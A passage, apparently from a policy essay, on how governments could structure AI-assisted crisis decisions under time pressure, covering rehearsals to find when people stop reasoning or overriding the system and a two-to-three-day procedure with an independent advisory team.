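La Rosa and Beretta warn that making people think before they see the advice may fail or even do harm when time is critical, so governments should rehearse the short version before they rely on it. In Erskine's report, Neil Renic suggests exercises, possibly in virtual reality, that gradually shorten the time for a decision and show when people stop reasoning about ethics or can no longer override the system. If that happens at 40 minutes, an hour-long procedure has little margin. With less than about ten minutes,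 there is no time for any of this, and a government has to fall back on defensive measures it approved beforehand.

The full version needs at least two or three days. The separate team spends the first day reading source reports and writing options. On the second, the team and the human planners exchange and criticize each other's papers, and the team looks for evidence that would settle the main disagreement. The leader then hears both groups together, while there is still time to send them back with a new question. George's conditions become realistic only on this timescale, because advisers who start with less information than their rivals need time to catch up. The extra days also let the team devise an option for this particular neighbour and border, which a file prepared in advance cannot provide. An example is a mutual withdrawal with inspectors from a third country that both governments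 trust.
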